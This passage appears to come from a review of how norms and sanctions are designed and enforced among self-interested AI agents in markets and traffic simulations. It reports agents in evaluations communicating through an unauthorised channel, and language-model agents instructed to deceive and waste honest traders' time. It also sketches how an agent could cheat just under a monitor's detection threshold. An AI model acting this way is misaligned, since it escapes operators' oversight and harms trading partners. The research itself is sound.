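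Oin and colleagues had trouble training the planner even with 50 players. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when the planner began by imitating three simple hand-written rules. Without this step, all eight failed, and on average only 5% of players ended up cooperating. The simpler rule derived from the planner is easier to transfer to networks of other sizes because it groups players by how connected they are relative to others, rather than by their exact number of connections.

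An operator could combine these methods by searching with cheap simulated agents and using language models only to test the finalists. At the price assumed earlier, testing 20 finalists on one path each with a million agents would cost $20,000. A large marketplace could afford that, but the search would miss any good norms the cheap simulation had rejected.

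## Keeping norms effective as agents adapt, join and leave

A set of norms can pass every test in simulation and later fail because the agents in the market have changed. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that different tax rules would be best if the agents reasoned differently or the mix of agents changed. The operator of an open market can't prevent such changes, since firms update their agents and new firms join.

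### How much enforcement a population needs

The examples so far mostly took the probability of detection as given, but an operator has to pay for monitoring. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, simulated selfish agents that travel along lanes between gateways. Each lane has an obligatory direction so agents don't get in each other's way. The authority turns round and fines any agent it catches going the wrong way. It keeps the fines, but pays for monitoring and for every sanction. The agents know how likely they are to be caught.

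With ten agents, fines covered the cost of enforcement up to a detection probability of about 9%, and the authority's profit was highest at 3%. Fagundes and colleagues warn that agents may obstruct each other at such a low probability. An authority funded by fines therefore has a reason to enforce a norm only partially, because it earns nothing from agents that obey.

To choose a better level, the operator has to know how agents respond to a norm. *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) shows how to model and calculate a norm's effect on an agent's sequence of decisions. Responses can differ a lot between populations. Suppose 1,000 sellers each have a cracked phone, the fine for hiding a crack is 100, and every hidden crack costs a buyer 50. Each percentage point of detection costs the platform 300.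 Some sellers would gain 10 by hiding the crack and others 30, so a detection probability of 11% deters the first group and 31% deters both. The table adds the costs of monitoring and hidden cracks, leaving out the fines.

| Detection probability | 900 sellers gain 10, 100 gain 30 | 100 sellers gain 10, 900 gain 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 11% | 8,300 | 48,300 |
| 31% | 9,300 | 9,300 |

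The best level for the first population is 11%. If the operator kept it after the mix of agents changed, the market would lose 39,000 more than necessary.

### Norms that no small minority can displace

Some norms need less enforcement because an agent that departs from them does worse. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) uses ideas from evolutionary game theory to search for such norms. Like Morales's earlier regulator, the program writes norms in response to conflicts, but it gives different norms to different agents and lets the more successful norms spread. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all agents follow it, no agent can do better by following another.

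In their traffic simulation, a round goes as follows:

1. Two cars reach a junction, both drive on, and they collide. The program records the situation as a game with two roles, the car on the left and the car on the right.
2. It writes four norms for this game. Under the first, nobody has to give way. The others require the left car, the right car or both to give way. Each norm goes to a quarter of the cars.
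3. As cars meet at the junction, the program records their rewards, which are 0 for colliding, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for driving on safely. Recent rewards count more.
4. It calculates each norm's fitness, meaning the average reward from following it. Norms with above-average fitness gain followers and the rest lose them.

Morales and colleagues work through a version with only the first two norms, each followed by half the cars. A car that never gives way always collides when it is on the left, because neither norm makes the right car stop. When it is on the right, it gets through half the time. Its average reward is therefore 0.25. A car that gives way on the left earns 0.7 there and gets through half the time on the right, for an average of 0.6. The population's average is 0.425. The new share of cars that give way on the left is

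0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425) = 0.5875

so this norm goes from 50% of the cars to about 59% in one round.

A lone newcomer's rewards show why the norm lasts once it has won. Suppose every other car gives way on the left.

| Newcomer's norm | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way on the left | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Never give way | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
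| Give way on the right | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

A newcomer does best by doing what everyone else does. Giving way on the right would be just as stable if everyone did it. In 1,000 simulations, cars adopted one rule in 49% of such cases and the other in 51%. Where both cars had to stop to avoid a crash, they always adopted the norm that makes both give way. The simulations settled after 54 rounds on average.

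The results were less clear for cars following another car. Keeping a safe distance brings a reward of 0.7, while driving on brings a reward of 1 unless the car in front stops, so driving on has the higher expected reward whenever the risk of a collision is below 30%. According to the paper's text, cars adopted the safe norm in 90% of these cases, but one of its tables gives 10%. The 90% figure fits better with the paper's finding that cars with similar rewards avoided up to 93% of collisions.

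Morales and colleagues also varied the reward for stopping, to represent populations in more or less of a hurry. When stopping was worth nothing, the cars settled on never giving way and avoided no collisions. When stopping was worth as much as driving on, they all gave way to each other and stood still forever. Both outcomes were stable, so a stable norm can still be a bad one. Morales and colleagues say their method cannot produce norms that serve a common goal against the agents' own interests, and they plan to add sanctions to do this.

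To test stability, they started 100 simulations with norms that had won earlier and introduced cars with random alternative norms in every round. After 400 rounds, the original norms had prevailed in every simulation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the printed fitness formula multiplies a norm's rewards by its share of followers. That does no harm when two norms have half the cars each, but it lowers a rare norm's fitness simply because few cars follow it.

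For example, if 1% of cars give way on the left and the rest never give way, the first group earns 0.355 on average and the second 0.005. The formula gives the first group a fitness of 0.007 and the second 0.010, so the better norm would die out. With these rewards, that norm would spread only if more than 15% of cars already followed it. A program that used this formula would have eliminated most newcomers however well they did. Morales and colleagues also claim that where both cars must stop, a single car that always gives way can take over any population, which the formula would not always allow. Their program may therefore have used a different formula. The table of newcomers' rewards doesn't depend on the formula.

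Even a truly stable norm can withstand only small groups that follow a different one. If more than half of the cars at the junction came from a city where the car on the right gives way, they would do better than the locals, and the norm would change to theirs. A marketplace could face the same problem if one popular assistant suddenly brought in most of its buyers.

### Revising sanctions while the system runs

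When agents have no interest of their own in following a norm, the operator needs sanctions, and may have to change them as conditions change. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a program that revises sanctions automatically. Their example is a ring road with two lanes. The city council wants cars to complete a loop quickly and few of them to stop. It enforces a speed limit of 50 km/h with a fine of €100, and a minimum distance of two metres between cars with a fine of €20.

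The program monitors whether cars obey each norm and whether the traffic meets each of the council's objectives. It keeps separate records for light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle on the road. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. The network estimates how likely the traffic is to meet an objective when cars obey a norm and when they violate it.

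Dell'Anna and colleagues deliberately don't assume that violations are bad for the system. Suppose that in heavy traffic the number of halted cars stays low in 75% of the periods when drivers keep to the speed limit, but in only 30% of the periods when they don't. The limit seems to help, which is a reason to have the program increase compliance. If the figures in light traffic are 90% and 95%, the limit is ineffective there and the program could lower the fine.

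How much the program should change the fine depends on what drivers would pay to break the norm, which the program is assumed to know. If cautious drivers would pay up to €30 to speed and brave drivers up to €120, every whole-euro fine from €31 to €120 stops only the cautious drivers. The program therefore needs to consider only three levels of fine, which stop nobody, the cautious drivers or everybody. With two such norms, it has nine combinations to consider for each traffic condition, compared with 22,801 if it tried every whole-euro fine from €0 to €150 for both.

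Dell'Anna and colleagues tested six strategies for revising sanctions in a traffic simulator and report that the program quickly found the best sanctions. An earlier version handled one norm at a time. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019), two strategies that used the network and the drivers' preferences found a solution faster than strategies without this information.

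These results depend on the generous assumptions that the program detects every violation, has an accurate estimate of the drivers' preferences, and enforces norms that never conflict. The program also learns from correlations, which can be misleading. Nobody can speed in a traffic jam, so obedience and halted cars will often occur together even if the speed limit didn't cause the jam. Keeping separate records for heavy traffic reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A firm that understood the program could also exploit it by having its cars obey the limit in a way that holds up traffic until the program lowers the fine.

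### Detection in large, open markets

Perfect monitoring is especially unrealistic in a large market. Suppose a marketplace can inspect 400 sales a day and a seller gains 30 by hiding a crack. With 1,000 sales a day, the marketplace catches 40% of offenders, and a fine of 100 is enough. With a million sales, it catches 0.04%, and the fine would have to exceed 75,000. The marketplace could instead pay for more inspections. If every inspection costs the same, keeping detection at 40% costs a thousand times as much when sales grow a thousandfold, and the marketplace could cover this with the same small fee on each sale. In their lane simulation, Fagundes and colleagues assume for the sake of example that monitoring costs grow exponentially with the number of agents.

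Sellers may also escape a large fine by changing identity. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) points out that operators can copy or replace agents and run them under changing identities, which weakens reputations and makes sanctions harder to enforce. If a banned or fined seller can open a new account for 20, a fine of 100 costs it at most 20. Even if the platform detects 40% of violations, the expected penalty is at most 8. Törnberg wants an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent, and records of what the agent did and which model it ran on. A platform could also require a deposit of 100, which a seller would forfeit by abandoning its account.

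A platform's norms may not cover everything its agents do together, because some interactions may escape monitoring. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations communicated through an unauthorised channel.

Yan and colleagues propose that agents enforce norms themselves when central coordination becomes impractical. But the punisher bears the burden of punishing a cheat while everyone benefits, so a selfish agent has an incentive to leave it to others. A recent experiment compared this kind of enforcement with several alternatives.

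### A marketplace with hostile newcomers

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 agents, all copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 instructed to maximise their own gains. Each agent produces one of three goods. Producing a unit lowers its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raises it by 3. An agent that produces two units and trades them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore has a net gain of 4. Each agent barters with seven to nine neighbours, and either partner in a trade can cheat by taking the other's goods without delivering its own.

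Four hostile agents that always cheat joined the market after round 50, four more after round 100, and eight more after round 150. From then on, hostile agents made up 16 of the 34 in the market. Ng and Shen ran the market once under each of eight arrangements. The table shows how much an honest agent gained on average in the first 50 rounds, the last 50, and all 200.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
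|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: if both traders delegate a trade to a neutral program, neither can cheat | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and ask for new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| A program monitors trades, issues fines and suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
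| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Voluntary punishment did worst, even before any hostile agent had joined. Mediation, which is close to a regimented norm that traders can opt into, did best. The mediator carries out both sides of the trade, so it doesn't have to detect cheating or identify newcomers. It works so well here because it can check everything that matters about the goods. In a phone market, it could ensure that the phone and the money change hands, but it couldn't guarantee that the phone won't overheat. Incomplete rules usually have this limit.

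Monitoring with fines also worked well when hostile agents joined, but these agents were easy to catch. One of the program's tests flags any agent that cheats in more than 40% of its recent trades, and they cheated in every trade. A cleverer agent could avoid being flagged by cheating different partners in two out of every five trades.

Contracts did worse here than no mechanism at all, although they did best in the games that Tewolde and colleagues used, where a single good contract could settle the whole game. In this setting, agents had to keep negotiating and signing new contracts, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages.

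Ng and Shen then had language models play the hostile agents in the market with mediation, and rewrote the models' instructions five times to make them more damaging. The last version reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%. Its agents cited real trades from the public record and added claims that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also sent hundreds of proposals meant to waste honest agents' time. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less than when the hostile agents were simple programs. A rule against false statements would not have helped much, since the monitor could not have checked the claims either.

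Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it. But the market without a mechanism didn't collapse either, and they never tested it against the strongest attack, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection mediation added. They also ran each arrangement only once, and the ranking in the middle of the table could easily change in a second run. The first version of the hostile instructions raised honest agents' gains by 14%, more than the last version lowered them. Ng and Shen suggest that the hostile agents helped by providing extra trade, but chance could also explain some of the difference.

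### Several platforms, and the authority to change norms

All these experiments use one set of norms, but a real agent may trade on several platforms at once. Suppose a marketplace requires a listed phone to be available for immediate purchase, and an auction site forbids withdrawing a phone once somebody has bid. An agent can obey both rules if it lists the phone on only one site, but if it lists the phone on both, a marketplace buyer can force it to break one of them after somebody has bid.

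Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, developed a method, with a proof of concept, for an agent to manage conflicting norms when its actions have uncertain results. The method helps the agent choose consistently, but gives neither platform a say in the choice. A selfish agent would compare expected fines. If the marketplace fines violations 50 and catches half, while the auction site fines them 100 and catches a tenth, the agent expects to lose 25 for breaking the marketplace's rule and 10 for breaking the auction site's, so it lets down the bidder. The auction site could raise its fine above 250, and the marketplace could then raise its own, without either finding out which rule matters more to buyers. Simulating each site separately would not reveal the conflict. The platforms would have to agree on which rule takes priority, or share enough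 information to remove a listing everywhere once the phone has sold.

Such an agreement needs someone with the authority to make and change it. Törnberg uses Elinor Ostrom's distinction between rules for everyday interactions, rules for making collective decisions, and constitutional rules about who has authority. On the ring road, a program can adjust the fines every hour, but the council chooses the objectives. Törnberg would keep that division, so humans would set the purposes and acceptable risks and answer to the people affected, while agents would decide how to carry out their tasks.

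He also wants enforcers to record their decisions and reasons and to allow independent appeals, so that a seller suspended by a monitoring program could challenge the evidence. He accepts that appeals may repeat the original bias, and that judging enforcers by their past performance could concentrate power among the established ones. Pierucci and colleagues propose setting out such arrangements in a governance graph, which specifies who may act, what can be observed, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. In the companion experiment with colluding firms, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested how well one such graph enforces rules, but not who should be allowed to rewrite it.

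Törnberg's principles come from research on human institutions, and he says they may not work for AI agents. He proposes testing them by placing matched populations of agents under different rules. MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents, implements five of his seven principles and could host such experiments. For now, MoltJournal is only an illustration. A journal's operator can also refuse any submission, which gives it more control than an auction site has over what its bidders do elsewhere.
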